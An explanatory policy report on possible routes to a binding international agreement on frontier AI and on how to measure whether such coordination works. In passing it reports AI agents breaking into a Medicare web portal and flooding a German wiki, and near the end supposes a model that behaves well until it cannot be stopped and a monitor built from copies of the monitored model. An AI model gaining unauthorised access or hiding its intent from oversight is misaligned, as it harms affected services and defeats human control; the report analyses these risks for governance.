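Governments, companies and researchers now discuss five routes to a binding agreement, which differ mainly in who has to act first and how much the first commitment requires. Singapore has also proposed a treaty, which falls under one of these routes. Inspectors would find it hard to do their work without access to Singapore's data centres.

| Route | Who must join first | What they promise first | Obstacle it removes | Obstacle it leaves |
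|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN framework convention | Enough states to bring it into force | Cooperation on science, testing and incident reports | Most countries have no say | The leading powers can stay out or promise little |
| New institution | A group of founding states | Money, staff and information | Nobody has the job of comparing tests or checking claims | It can inspect only those who let it in |
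| US–China bargain | The United States and China | Warnings about incidents | Each fears holding back alone | Verification, and the resentment of everyone else |
| Club of the willing | Like-minded states and some companies | Common tests, perhaps as a condition of market access | Washington and Beijing can block a global text | Little hold over the developers' home governments |
| Converging national laws | Legislatures, above all the US Congress | Duties for each country's own developers | Governments lack the domestic law a treaty would need | Any country can repeal its law |

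### A UN framework convention

On 26 September 2026, Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, asked the General Assembly to explore "the idea of a UN Framework Convention on AI Safeguards", according to *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety* (Garekar, 2026). A framework convention is a treaty that sets principles and institutions first and leaves specific obligations to later protocols. President Erdoğan of Turkey also asked for a common legal framework in his speech.

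Balakrishnan thinks it is too late to call for a halt, given the rivalry between the superpowers and the money at stake. He would therefore start with steps much easier than a compute limit. Countries could build a shared understanding of what AI can do, make their test methods comparable and quickly report serious incidents to one another, even while they disagree about how to govern the technology (CNA's *Singapore proposes UN framework for global AI safeguards*). He said the basic difficulty is a lack of trust between countries.

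Garekar compares the idea to the UN climate convention of 1992. Nearly every state joined, including the United States, because the convention obliged them to report emissions and cooperate but set no binding cuts. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 added binding targets for industrialised countries but none for China or India. The US Senate had voted 95–0 that summer against signing any treaty of that kind, and the United States never ratified the protocol. Kyoto took effect only in 2005, and Canada, which was far from meeting its target, announced in 2011 that it would withdraw.

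Governments tried the opposite approach with the Paris Agreement of 2015. Each country sets its own target and is legally required to submit it and report on progress, but not to meet it. Almost every country joined. By 2015, the world's yearly carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels were more than 50% higher than in 1992.

The Paris negotiators had accepted weaker commitments so that more states would join. An AI agreement on the same model might let each state declare its own ceiling on training compute and report how much its developers used. That would at least produce comparable figures, and a US president could probably join without Senate approval, as Barack Obama did with Paris. A later president could also withdraw without it. Donald Trump has taken the United States out of the Paris Agreement twice, and in January 2026 he announced that it would also leave the 1992 UN climate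 convention.

The Kyoto Protocol entered into force almost thirteen years after the climate convention was adopted, more than three times as long as GPT-4 has existed. Framework conventions can lead to binding rules faster, though. Governments adopted the Montreal Protocol two years after the framework convention on the ozone layer. The United States supported the Montreal Protocol but not Kyoto, which suggests that the form of a treaty matters less than whether the leading power supports it.

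### Twenty years of talks on cyberattacks

The UN's talks on how states should behave in cyberspace are a closer precedent than climate talks because, like talks on AI, they concern software and involve military rivals. The UN first convened a group of government experts in 2004. In 2015 a later group agreed on 11 voluntary norms, which the General Assembly endorsed. Under these norms, states should not attack each other's critical infrastructure or emergency response teams, and should report vulnerabilities responsibly.

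The next group ended in 2017 without agreement on self-defence and the laws of war. The General Assembly then set up two rival forums: a Russian-sponsored working group open to all members and a US-backed expert group. Both reaffirmed the 11 norms in 2021. Singapore's ambassador chaired a second working group from 2021 to 2025. A permanent UN forum has since taken over, and its conclusions are not binding either.

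The columnist in The Indian Express concludes from the cyber talks that states can agree on norms only if the main adversaries take part, and that a decade of talks is too long for a technology that changes every few months. He still thinks the norms were worthwhile because they built habits of consultation and a common vocabulary. There is less evidence that the norms restrained anyone. In December 2015, five months after the experts finished their report, hackers whom the United States and its allies later linked to Russia cut off electricity to more than 200,000 Ukrainian customers.

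In December 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted a binding convention on cybercrime, about five years after deciding to negotiate one. It obliges its parties to outlaw various cybercrimes and to help one another collect evidence. States evidently find it easier to agree to control criminals than to agree to restrain their own intelligence services.

Frontier AI falls between the subjects of the cybercrime convention and the talks on state conduct, because private companies build the models and governments increasingly treat them as national assets. A treaty that obliged each state to make its developers report incidents would be more like the cybercrime convention. Limits on what a state's own laboratories may train would meet the same resistance as the talks on state conduct.

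### A new institution

Five days before Balakrishnan's speech, the leaders of Finland and Norway published a call for control of frontier models. Leaders or foreign ministers of 20 countries signed it, including those of Germany, Canada, Australia, Kenya, South Africa, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates, as did the president of the European Commission. India, the United States and China did not sign.

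The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) asks UN members to "explore creating an international institution, able to set standards, enable verification, and convene states" when models cross capability thresholds. A government could sign the call, study the idea and then decide against it. Some press reports make the call sound stronger than it is. Garekar describes it as a demand for binding international oversight, but the full text does not use the word "binding". It uses "mandatory" once, about the testing that companies should include in their own safety protocols.

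It can make sense to create an institution before there are obligations for it to enforce. The International Atomic Energy Agency opened in 1957, but governments agreed on the treaty that obliges most states to accept its inspections only in 1968. By then the agency had staff and methods. An AI institution could spend its early years comparing test results and keeping a list of emergency contacts, neither of which would require the US government's permission.

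The proposed institution might also have to compete with a world AI cooperation organisation that China has proposed. The Indian Express reports that many developing countries find China's offer attractive because Beijing presents AI as a right to development. Two institutions with different members could write incompatible standards.

Guterres set a deadline for a framework but did not say what legal form it should take. At Bridgetown on 23 November, he asked member states to develop a "principles-based multilateral framework for AI risk management" within the next year, with independent oversight (The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026)). By the end of the day he was asking them to "begin discussions" on one, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*. UA.News' *Guterres calls for global AI safety rules*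 reported that the framework would cover common safety measures, coordinated testing, basic transparency and independent evaluation of frontier models. He wants national approaches to be compatible but does not expect them to be identical.

A year is short by UN standards. Berliner Zeitung noted that, just before the summit, diplomats in Geneva extended their talks on autonomous weapons until 2028. Those talks began in 2014. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, eleven months before his deadline. He has promised to advise his successor that humanity needs to control AI properly, but member states had not yet chosen a successor on the day of the summit.

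The most practical part of Guterres's plan concerns countries that cannot test models or respond to incidents. High-income countries have about 500 teams that can respond to AI incidents and low-income countries have six, according to figures from the UN's technology envoy in Mediafax's *Omenirea trebuie să păstreze controlul asupra propriei lumi*. Guterres has proposed a fund to build these skills, starting with about $3 billion, though the summit's declaration names no donors. An institution could help countries without them even if both AI powers ignored it.

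### A bargain between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China could also agree on terms between themselves and invite other countries to join later. Their agreement would cover 90% of the computing power in leading AI supercomputers, according to the UN panel's figures.

Rival powers have negotiated a binding treaty on a dangerous technology before. In August 1967 the United States and the Soviet Union put forward identical drafts of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature less than a year later. In the meantime, states without nuclear weapons won help with civilian nuclear power and a promise by the nuclear powers to negotiate on disarmament. Nearly every country has now joined, but France and China waited until 1992 and India never has. Many members also complain that the nuclear powers have not kept their promises.

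Climate diplomacy provides a less demanding model. In November 2014, Obama and Xi jointly announced their countries' emissions goals, thirteen months before the Paris conference. Each government chose its own goals, and they were quite different. With a similar announcement on AI, the two unequal countries would not have to agree on one number, though each would still want to check the other's figures.

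The channel for AI incidents is the obvious first step and has some support in Congress. Senator Maria Cantwell, the leading Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, wants a secure line to Beijing, modelled on the Cold War "red phone", for incidents that could threaten either country. She also proposes common safety standards among allies (MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI*).

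A bilateral bargain could ease the fear of holding back alone, but it would not resolve a deadlock. As long as the White House would rather race than accept limits, the two governments can agree on warnings and perhaps a few military rules, but not on a compute cap. Other countries might not welcome such a bargain either. Balakrishnan told the General Assembly that no arrangement will last unless all states have a real stake in it, including those without the best models or the most money.

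### A club of willing states and companies

France wants to start with the states and companies that are willing to join. In a video message to the Bridgetown summit, Macron said that 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed the Paris Call, and that accepting its principles should be a condition of access to markets, dpa-AFX reported. Two weeks earlier, six states and ten companies had signed. The proposed condition is more important than the extra signatures because it would deny market access to those who reject a text that is now voluntary.

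How much a club of countries can demand of a developer depends on how much its members buy. Suppose a developer earns $40 billion a year, including $6 billion from the club's countries. To keep those sales, it will accept outside tests that cost $100 million, but not a training limit that would cost it $12 billion in lost business worldwide. The club can enforce any rule that costs this developer less than 15% of its revenue, but none that costs more. If a large market such as India or Japan joined, the club could enforce more expensive rules.

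Middle powers, meaning countries with some economic or diplomatic weight but no leading developer, have the most reason to try this. They can agree on common tests and incident reports without waiting for the two governments that keep refusing. The Indian Express columnist argues that they should build a framework that both governments can join later. He also warns that a regime without China could become a Western club and lead China to form a bloc with its own standards. He therefore wants India, which belongs to neither camp, to join any open framework if it gets fair access to compute and models.

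The 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel landmines shows the promise and the weakness of an agreement made without the major powers. Canada invited governments to negotiate it in October 1996, and 122 states signed fourteen months later, without the United States, Russia or China. Most of the world's countries eventually joined. But between December 2025 and February 2026 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states left, because they feared an attack by Russia, which had never accepted the ban. Such an agreement lasts as long as its members can safely keep the rules while outsiders break them. They can do that with incident reporting, but a middle power that gave up training frontier models would have to trust the United States and China not to take advantage.

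### National laws and shared standards

A treaty on frontier models needs domestic laws to put it into effect, and some people would write those laws first. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three main proposals in the US Congress. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

| | FRONTIER Act (revised) | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) |
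|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Rep. Lori Trahan, Democrat | Sen. Adam Schiff, Democrat | Reps. Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs, Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, Republican |
| Who evaluates models | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Rule before release | No binding federal safety standard | Government approval | Models must meet government standards |
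| Limits on the pace of development | Not directly | Not directly | The regulator may require them |

The last row matters most for a treaty. Under the SAFE AI Act, the Commerce Department's testing centre, CAISI, could hold companies to limits on how fast capabilities grow or on "inputs to the development of frontier models". Compute is one of those inputs, so the Act could be the statute a president would need to carry out a compute agreement.

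The bill is far from passing. Hashim and colleagues, who favour strict regulation, see its single Republican sponsor as a start but think its timetable is too slow. The Commerce Secretary could halt dangerous models almost immediately, but most of the other measures would begin only after 18 months. If Congress passed the bill in March 2027, they would start in September 2028. Proposals that have not passed when the present Congress ends in early January will lapse, though their sponsors can reintroduce them. The Democrats will then control Congress, but Trump, who has repeatedly rejected new AI regulation, could veto any bill they pass.

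Opinion in Congress has nevertheless moved quickly. In June the FRONTIER Act's provisions were part of a 269-page draft by Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte that would have overridden, for three years, state laws on how developers build models, according to Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*. None of the three current proposals would override stronger state laws. This change may have lost Republican support, since Obernolte has not formally joined the revised bill. Industry support is also limited. In October Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and thought it might make a dangerous release harder to stop than it is now.

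A national law can lead to a treaty because the companies it restrains want their foreign rivals to face the same rule. In 1977 the United States made it a crime for its companies to bribe foreign officials. The companies complained that European competitors could still pay bribes, and in some countries even deduct them from their taxes. The US government then pressed other governments until the OECD countries signed a convention against foreign bribery in 1997. This is the most encouraging precedent for the national route, although it took twenty years. Schiff argues similarly that AI companies face a worldwide collective action problem that voluntary pledges cannot solve (MeriTalk's *Schiff Rejects AI Industry Self-Policing, Calls for Federal Oversight*).

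OpenAI would begin with technical standards. In September it proposed that the United States lead an international effort to agree on how to measure capabilities, track the automation of AI research, and rank incidents by severity. AI safety institutes in countries such as Britain, Japan, India and South Korea would take part, with CAISI at the centre. Each country would decide whether to write the standards into its own law (Exame, *OpenAI pede que os EUA liderem um padrão global*, 2026). The standards would not by themselves require licences or approval before release, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Urges US To Lead Global Safety Standards For Frontier AI*.

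This is probably the proposal the present administration could accept most easily, because it creates no global regulator and keeps the United States in charge. American control may also make it unattractive to China. OpenAI argues that leading now will decide whether the United States "shapes the global AI framework" (Mint's *OpenAI seeks US-led framework for global frontier AI standards*), an argument that gives China little reason to adopt the result. Chinese engineers could still use the same severity scale without joining an American project.

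In *An Inside Look At How To Tame Unstoppable AI*, the auditor Anna August (2026) proposes that each country require developers to register frontier models before deployment, report incidents by a fixed legal deadline and admit independent auditors to their testing environments. Her plan would create more work for auditors like her, but it has the advantage that no country has to wait for another. She points out that none of these duties would slow anyone down. They would also do nothing to restrain the race, and any country's parliament could repeal them without consulting the others.

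### Whether only a crisis will produce agreement

All five routes may stall until something goes badly wrong. Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026), published in March, argues that rapid progress may become politically feasible only in a crisis, when the costs of inaction are too great to ignore. As a strategy, this rests on three premises:

1. A crisis raises the cost of inaction for the governments that are blocking an agreement.
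2. Governments then adopt texts that somebody has already prepared.
3. The world survives the crisis in good enough shape to act on it.

History gives the first two mixed support.

| Shock | Was a text ready? | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Atomic bombing of Japan, 1945 | No | The United States proposed international control in 1946, and the Soviet Union rejected the plan |
| Cuban missile crisis, 1962 | Partly, after years of talks on a test ban | A hotline and a partial test ban within ten months |
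| Chernobyl, 1986 | Yes, voluntary guidelines from 1985 | A convention on early notification within five months |
| Attacks of 11 September 2001 | Yes, a 1999 convention on terrorist financing with four ratifications | The convention was in force seven months later |
| WannaCry and NotPetya cyberattacks, 2017 | Only the voluntary cyber norms | No treaty on state conduct |
| Covid-19, 2020 | No | A pandemic agreement in May 2025, with the rules on sharing pathogens and vaccines left to an annex |

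The first premise fails when a shock also shows how valuable the dangerous technology is. Hiroshima caused widespread fear, but it also convinced Stalin that he needed a bomb. The United States and its allies later blamed the two cyberattacks of 2017 on North Korea and Russia, the states that a treaty most needed to restrain. An AI disaster could make an agreement more likely or less likely. In the hypothetical race, a disaster helps if it raises both governments' estimate of the risk from 1% to 10%, because the deadlock then becomes a stag hunt. If it mainly shows Beijing what an American model can do to a power grid, Beijing may race harder.

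Prepared texts seem to matter. Governments acted within months when they had one, but took five years over Covid-19. Six hand-picked cases are weak evidence, though. The quick agreements were also mostly narrow, obliging states to give warnings, install a telephone line or cut off money to terrorists. Even the test ban let the nuclear powers keep testing underground. On this evidence, a crisis is more likely to produce a convention on AI incidents than a cap on training.

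The break-ins of summer 2026 tested the argument on a small scale. The Finnish and Norwegian call, the White House Accord and the agreement on a US–China channel all came within about three months of the attack on Hugging Face. The Finnish and Norwegian call refers to AI systems gaining unauthorised access to real-world systems, but none of the three contains a duty to report such an event to other countries. The shock may have been too mild, but diplomats also had no draft convention to sign.

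Nobody can test the third premise in advance. People who expect superintelligence to escape human control think the first real disaster could also be the last, so they reject waiting for one as a strategy. Others expect smaller accidents first, as happened in 2026. Both groups have reason to want a text written beforehand. The experts who drafted the Chernobyl convention so quickly had the 1985 guidelines to work from.

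## Measuring whether coordination succeeds

Experts drafted the Chernobyl convention quickly, but this does not show that governments now warn one another sooner. Testing that would require comparing what governments have done in later accidents under the convention with what they would have done without it. Any agreement on frontier AI will need the same comparison.

### Output, outcome and impact

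Researchers who study treaties distinguish three kinds of effect, called outputs, outcomes and impacts. Outputs are the texts and bodies that governments produce, such as a treaty on incident reporting and an office to run it. Outcomes are changes in behaviour, such as developers warning foreign governments within days instead of months. Impacts are changes in the problem itself, which for frontier AI is the level of risk. An example would be fewer hospitals losing their computer systems because a warning came in time.

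Counting signatures measures only output. The Paris Call gained signatories in its first two weeks, but what each signatory was asked to do did not change.

Impact matters most, but analysts can rarely measure it. Helm and Sprinz (2000), in *Measuring the Effectiveness of International Environmental Regimes*, point out that reliable data are often lacking and that nature can take many years to recover after states change their behaviour. They therefore measure outcomes, such as how far each country cuts its emissions. This approach works for acid rain because chemistry links emissions to damage. Nobody has established a similar link between the speed of incident reports and the chance of an AI disaster, so even a good measure of outcomes leaves the impact of an AI agreement uncertain.

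### Participation, depth and compliance

An agreement can be measured by its participation (which states join), depth (how much it changes what they do) and compliance (whether they keep to it). A high figure for any one of these can look like success, but negotiators can often raise one by lowering another. For example, a vaguer text attracts more states and is easier to obey, but it reduces depth.

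States choose which treaties to join, so a high rate of compliance may show only that they promised little. Downs and colleagues illustrate the problem with a school board member who wants to know whether cutting rehearsals by 75% has harmed her district's orchestras. She attends fifteen concerts there and fifteen in a district that made no cuts. She hears equally few mistakes in both and decides that rehearsals make no difference, though her orchestras may have switched to easier pieces.

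In the same article's numerical example, two countries start with tariffs of 100%, and each would gain by cheating on an agreement to lower them. A treaty that cuts tariffs by 5% holds if a country that cheats faces two periods of retaliation. Even with permanent retaliation, the deepest cut that holds is about 37%. If the countries complied perfectly, it might be only because they had never attempted a deeper cut, such as 40%.

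### The effectiveness index

Helm and Sprinz combine depth and achievement in one number. They call an agreement, together with the bodies and habits around it, a regime, and define its effectiveness as

E = (actual − no-regime) / (optimum − no-regime).

"Actual" is what states did, "no-regime" is what they would have done without the agreement, and "optimum" is what a perfect agreement would have achieved. A score of 0 means the agreement changed nothing, and 1 means it achieved as much as a perfect one would have.

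They tested the index on a 1985 protocol that required its parties to cut sulphur dioxide emissions by 30% between 1980 and 1993. Emissions fell by 49% across the 25 countries studied, but experts estimated that they would have fallen by 41% without the treaty, partly because the economies of Eastern Europe collapsed. The optimum was 62%. E is therefore (49 − 41)/(62 − 41), or about 0.38 (0.39 using unrounded figures). Since the expected fall without a treaty was larger than the 30% required, checking compliance would have revealed almost nothing about the treaty's effect. Britain, which refused to sign, still cut its emissions by 35%.

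The no-regime level came from interviews. In ten countries, researchers asked at least one senior expert each from government, environmental groups and universities what would have happened without the protocol. One specialist with long experience of the regime answered the same questions for every country, and Helm and Sprinz averaged the two estimates where they differed. For a second protocol, on nitrogen oxides, they had only the specialist's estimates, so its score of 0.31 is less reliable. Analysts can also estimate the no-regime level by extending the trend from before the agreement or building a statistical model. Every method involves some speculation, but analysts need such an estimate to work out what an agreement caused.

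The optimum is just as hard to estimate. Analysts cannot simply use the treaty's own target, because a treaty with an easy target would then look perfect. Eliminating all harm is not the right standard either, since it may cost far more than it is worth. (Helm and Sprinz give the example of a worldwide defence against asteroids.) They calculate the optimum in three steps:

1. Assume that without a treaty, each country cuts emissions until preventing another tonne would cost as much as the damage that tonne does at home.
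2. Use the no-regime estimate to infer how much each government is willing to pay to avoid damage.
3. Add the damage that emissions do abroad, and find the cuts that minimise the total cost to all countries together.

The result depends heavily on assumptions, so two careful teams could give the same treaty different scores. If damage is assumed to rise linearly with excess pollution instead of ever more steeply, the optimum for sulphur dioxide becomes 76% and the score drops to 0.24. *The Oslo-Potsdam Solution to Measuring Regime Effectiveness* (Hovi, Sprinz and Underdal, 2003) compares this method with that of another team, which worked through a hierarchy of steps to find the optimum.

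Both estimates would be harder to make for AI, because the technology changes so fast that a trend from two years ago is a poor guide. But no binding regime exists yet, so analysts can observe the no-regime level directly if somebody records it now. That record would be more reliable than asking experts in 2035 what companies would have done in 2027.

### A treaty that scores 83% and 0.19

Suppose 100 AI incidents cross a border in a year. The affected states would learn of 10 within 72 hours without an agreement and 25 with one. The most they could learn of in that time is 90, because some incidents are too hard to detect or trace quickly. E, the share of the possible improvement that the agreement achieves, is (25 − 10)/(90 − 10) = 15/80, or about 0.19.

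Now suppose the agreement covers only 30 of the 100 incidents, and all 25 reports concern those 30. Compliance is then 25/30, or 83%. A government defending the agreement could correctly quote this figure, and a critic could correctly quote 0.19, because compliance compares the reports with what the parties promised, while E compares them with what was possible.

The 83% compliance rate doesn't count the 70 incidents that the rules leave out, and it includes 10 reports that would have been made without any rules. An E of 0.19 doesn't show how well the parties complied. A reader who saw only that low score might ask for tougher penalties, but even perfect compliance would produce only 30 reports and raise E to 0.25. Rules that covered more incidents could raise it much further. E also counts a stray test file on a statistics server and an attack on a power grid as one incident each, and it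 depends on a guess about how many incidents would have been reported without the rules. If that number is 20 instead of 10, E falls to 5/70, or 0.07.

The next table compares this agreement with two others the same governments might have signed. The 40 states in the last row are assumed to include those where the leading developers are based.

| Duty in the treaty | States that join | Incidents covered | Reports within 72 hours | Compliance | E |
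|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Consider" reporting | 190 | 0 | 10 | Nobody can be in breach | 0 |
| Report the gravest incidents | 120 | 30 | 25 | 83% | 0.19 |
| Report most incidents | 40 | 80 | 50 | 63% | 0.50 |

Participation and compliance both fall from one row to the next, while effectiveness rises.

### When more reports are good news

A successful reporting agreement will probably make AI look more dangerous at first, because companies will report a larger share of incidents. If they report 10% of 1,000 incidents one year and 25% of 800 the next, the public hears of 200 incidents instead of 100, even though the actual number fell by a fifth.

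Similarly, the number of known incidents rose in 2026 because OpenAI searched "billions of agent evaluation and training runs", as Information Age reported, and found the Medicare breach among them.

The number of incidents also depends on who counts them. Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, said the models' interactions with three other Australian sites appeared to be "entirely normal", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. A tally for Australia could therefore be one incident or four. Software that collects incidents from the news introduces other errors. In July the OECD's monitor listed a ChatGPT outage, although according to the entry itself the outage had caused no harm as the OECD defines it (OECD's *Global Outage Disrupts OpenAI's ChatGPT and Codex Services* (2026)).

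Two separate lists of incidents can help to estimate the total, including incidents on neither list. Biologists count fish in a lake in a similar way, by marking one catch and counting the marked fish in the next. Suppose developers report 40 incidents, governments independently detect 30, and 12 appear on both lists. The developers reported 12 of the governments' 30, or 40%. If they also reported 40% of all incidents, the total is 40/0.4 = 100. The method assumes that appearing on one list does not make an incident more likely to appear on the other. If large incidents are more likely than small ones to appear on both lists, as is probably the case, the true total is higher.

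Other evidence can distinguish better reporting from greater harm. If companies discover incidents sooner and a growing share of their reports concern minor events, reporting is probably improving. Harm is probably rising if AI agents disrupt service more often at hospitals and power companies, which record their failures anyway.

### What existing indices measure

Most published measures of AI governance concern outputs, so a country can score well on them even if it never enforces its rules. The *Global Index on Responsible AI 2026* (2026) compares countries' AI policies, government initiatives and civil-society activity. According to its methodology, it does not assess whether these measures work or how AI affects people's rights. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) is more detailed, recording for each provision who has the duty, what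 triggers it and who carries out any evaluation. It also separates rules that researchers have confirmed to be absent from cases where they are unsure, which many indices fail to do.

*What Does AI Success Look Like?* (2026) examines 13 documents that international bodies issued between 2018 and 2025, and reads them as expressing different visions of successful AI. Those visions sometimes conflict, so governments would have to agree on what success is before they could measure it together.

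Companies can rewrite their safety promises without telling anyone, so those promises need to be tracked separately. *Silent Revision* (2026) compares versions of developers' safety frameworks sentence by sentence to find undisclosed changes. It counts a sentence as a commitment whether the company says it "will" or "must" do something or only that it "may" or "could". The number of commitments could therefore stay the same while every promise became weaker, so the study also records what each commitment covers, including whether a bad test result obliges the company to act.

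The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) comes closest to assessing international coordination. The conference is an international organisation based in Beijing. Chinese researchers wrote the report, and one Chinese academic and one from Cambridge led the programme behind it. The report rates 24 countries on 22 indicators, using public information up to 31 August 2026. The table gives the number of countries with "relatively stable arrangements" for some of the indicators.

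| Arrangement | Countries, out of 24 |
|---|---|
| Setting and updating standards | 16 |
| Taking part in international bodies and sharing evaluation protocols | 14 |
| Cross-border notification, case sharing and joint exercises | 7 |
| Reporting incidents and sharing near misses | 6 |
| Registering AI systems and auditing their activity | 6 |
| Limiting what AI systems may do once deployed | 5 |

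Twice as many countries take part in international bodies as have stable arrangements to warn one another. This fits the record of declarations since Bletchley. The ratings are based on published evidence, so they would be too low for a government that shares warnings secretly and too high for one that has an impressive procedure but doesn't use it. The assessment also leaves out military AI.

### Five indicators closer to behaviour

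Governments could track coordination with five indicators that concern what states and companies do. Each has a weakness that somebody could exploit or overlook.

| Indicator | Data source | Known distortion |
|---|---|---|
| Share of world AI compute under declared oversight | Estimates of chip sales and ownership, customs records, owners' declarations | Hidden chips are missing from the total, so the share looks too high |
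| Share of frontier models on a record that other states can read | National registries and developers' published reports | There is no agreed list of frontier models, and one entry may cover a whole family |
| Time from incident to foreign notification | Company reports, documents from affected governments | Incidents that nobody reports have no time to record, so the average looks too short |
| Share of evaluations accepted across borders | Regulators' decisions, if they publish them | The share rises if countries accept weak tests |
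| Duties that survive a change of government | Statute books and repeal orders | A duty that nobody enforces survives easily |

**Compute.** No state or company declares its AI chips to an international body, so the declared share of the world's AI chips is, strictly, zero. A looser measure would count the chips used by developers that have some legal reporting duty. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceXAI together used the equivalent of about 6.1 million H100s at the end of 2025. That is roughly 30% of a world stock of about 20 million. All five probably have duties under EU or Californian law, although these laws cover their models and not their chips. The error margins are wide, and Google DeepMind's use could be anywhere from 1 million to 2.5 million H100 equivalents.

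Five American companies owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI, but they rent much of it to others. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* counts rented chips as belonging to the cloud company. It does not track where chips are, and it leaves out chips smuggled into China.

China is the largest gap in the data. *AI climate trajectories shaped by growth, power choices and decarbonization* (2026) projects AI data-centre capacity in 2030 from companies' announced plans, and gives the United States 73% and China 5%. The UN panel estimates that China's present share of AI supercomputing power is three times that. The two figures measure different things, but Chinese plans are also much less public. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats its Chinese figures as lower bounds and leaves China out of its chart of planned clusters. An indicator built on such data could overstate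 the share of the world's chips under oversight, because unknown chips would be missing from the total.

No model register exists that all states can read. The nearest figure comes from AIAL's August count of training-data summaries, which implies that about two-thirds of the expected summaries were public. That count measures compliance with one European rule and includes many models that are far from the frontier. Nobody can calculate the share for frontier models, because laboratories have not yet released some of the most capable ones.

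To measure notification time, an agreement would have to specify when the count starts. In the Medicare case, the delay was 84 days from the breach but only 30 from its discovery. OpenAI reported to New South Wales much faster, within 48 hours, but two cases are too few to establish a trend, and no dates are public for most of the dozens of others that Albanese mentioned.

Company disclosures would not have filled the gap. On 16 September OpenAI published a framework for reporting misaligned behaviour, along with six reports, none of which covered the Medicare breach. Cases affecting third parties go on a "Slow Track", according to Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*. An analyst who relied on the six reports would have missed the type of incident that matters most for this indicator. Some events may never trigger a legal reporting deadline. When OpenAI's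 agents filled a German wiki, the case did not fit neatly into any category of the EU code, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*. Reuters' *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* reported that both OpenAI and Anthropic have acknowledged to Australia's parliament that they currently decide for themselves whether to notify anyone.

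**Accepted evaluations.** Nobody publishes the number of frontier model tests that one government has carried out and another has accepted. The World Internet Conference found that fewer than 30% of its 24 countries had stable arrangements for recognising one another's certificates, settling disputes and enforcing rules across borders. That figure does not show whether those countries have used the arrangements.

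One measure of success is whether legal duties survive a change of government. The clearest failure is in the United States. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) notes that President Trump revoked the executive orders that had created federal safety requirements. South Korea is more encouraging. Its parliament passed an AI law in December 2024, and the law came into force in January 2026 even though a president from another party had taken office in June 2025. However, the government promised not to impose fines for at least a year. California's law will go through its first change of governor in January 2027. There have been too few cases to calculate a meaningful survival rate.

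| Indicator | Reading in late 2026 | Missing data |
|---|---|---|
| Compute under declared oversight | Zero internationally; roughly 30% in the hands of developers with some legal duty | Most Chinese use, smuggled chips |
| Models on a readable record | No shared record; about two-thirds of expected EU summaries public | Internal models, an agreed list |
| Time to foreign notification | 84 days in one case, under 48 hours in another | Nearly all other cases |
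| Evaluations accepted abroad | No figure | Everything |
| Duties that outlast a government | Lost in the United States, kept in South Korea | Enough cases for a rate |

There is no binding global duty to report incidents, so the actual level is the no-regime level and E is zero. E is unknown for the soft instruments. OpenAI reported faster in New South Wales than in the Medicare case, but public criticism could explain the change as well as any declaration could.

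### Disasters too rare to count

The five indicators measure outcomes, but people worried about frontier AI mainly want to know about impact. One objection is that impact can never be measured, because catastrophes are too rare to leave a usable record and nobody could revise the estimate after one that killed everyone. Suppose that the yearly chance of a catastrophe is 1% and that a treaty halves it. The chance of a decade without a catastrophe is 90% without the treaty and 95% with it. Someone who initially gave the treaty a 50% chance of working should raise that only to 51% after ten years without a catastrophe. Even if the technology did not change, it would take about 300 such years to be 95% confident that the risk was below 1% a year.

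The arithmetic is right, and it rules out judging a treaty by the absence of disasters. Analysts in other dangerous fields have partial substitutes.

Near misses happen more often than disasters. If a treaty cut them from 40 a year to 20, a single year of data would be enough to make chance an unlikely explanation. But better reporting could hide the fall, and near misses are informative only if they have the same causes as disasters. In aviation they often do: in 1974, two crews misread the same approach instructions, and one of them crashed. The break-ins of 2026 may be similar warnings about loss of control. However, a model that behaved well until nobody could stop it would give no such warning, so a low count would offer the least reassurance to people who mainly fear that kind of model.

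Exercises measure how well governments would respond. The IAEA regularly tests its notification system, and its drills range from checking whether national contacts answer to simulating a serious accident. The World Internet Conference suggests learning from multinational exercises in public health. A simple drill for AI would send a test message to a contact in every country and time the replies. Such a test would have revealed Services Australia's slow inbox with little effort. A drill cannot show whether officials would choose to answer in a real dispute, and their failure to do so was the problem with the hotlines between Washington and Beijing.

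Process measures record whether companies and governments take the steps that should prevent a disaster, such as testing a model before release or keeping a working way to shut it down. In principle, analysts can combine these measures into an estimate of risk. If a disaster requires three safeguards to fail, and each fails in 10% of tests, the chance that all three fail is 0.1% if they fail independently. If one trick defeats all three, the chance could be as high as 10%. Such a shared weakness is a serious possibility for AI, because a developer may use copies of the same model to do the work, monitor it and review the monitoring. Testing each safeguard separately would miss this weakness, so auditors also need to attack all of them together.
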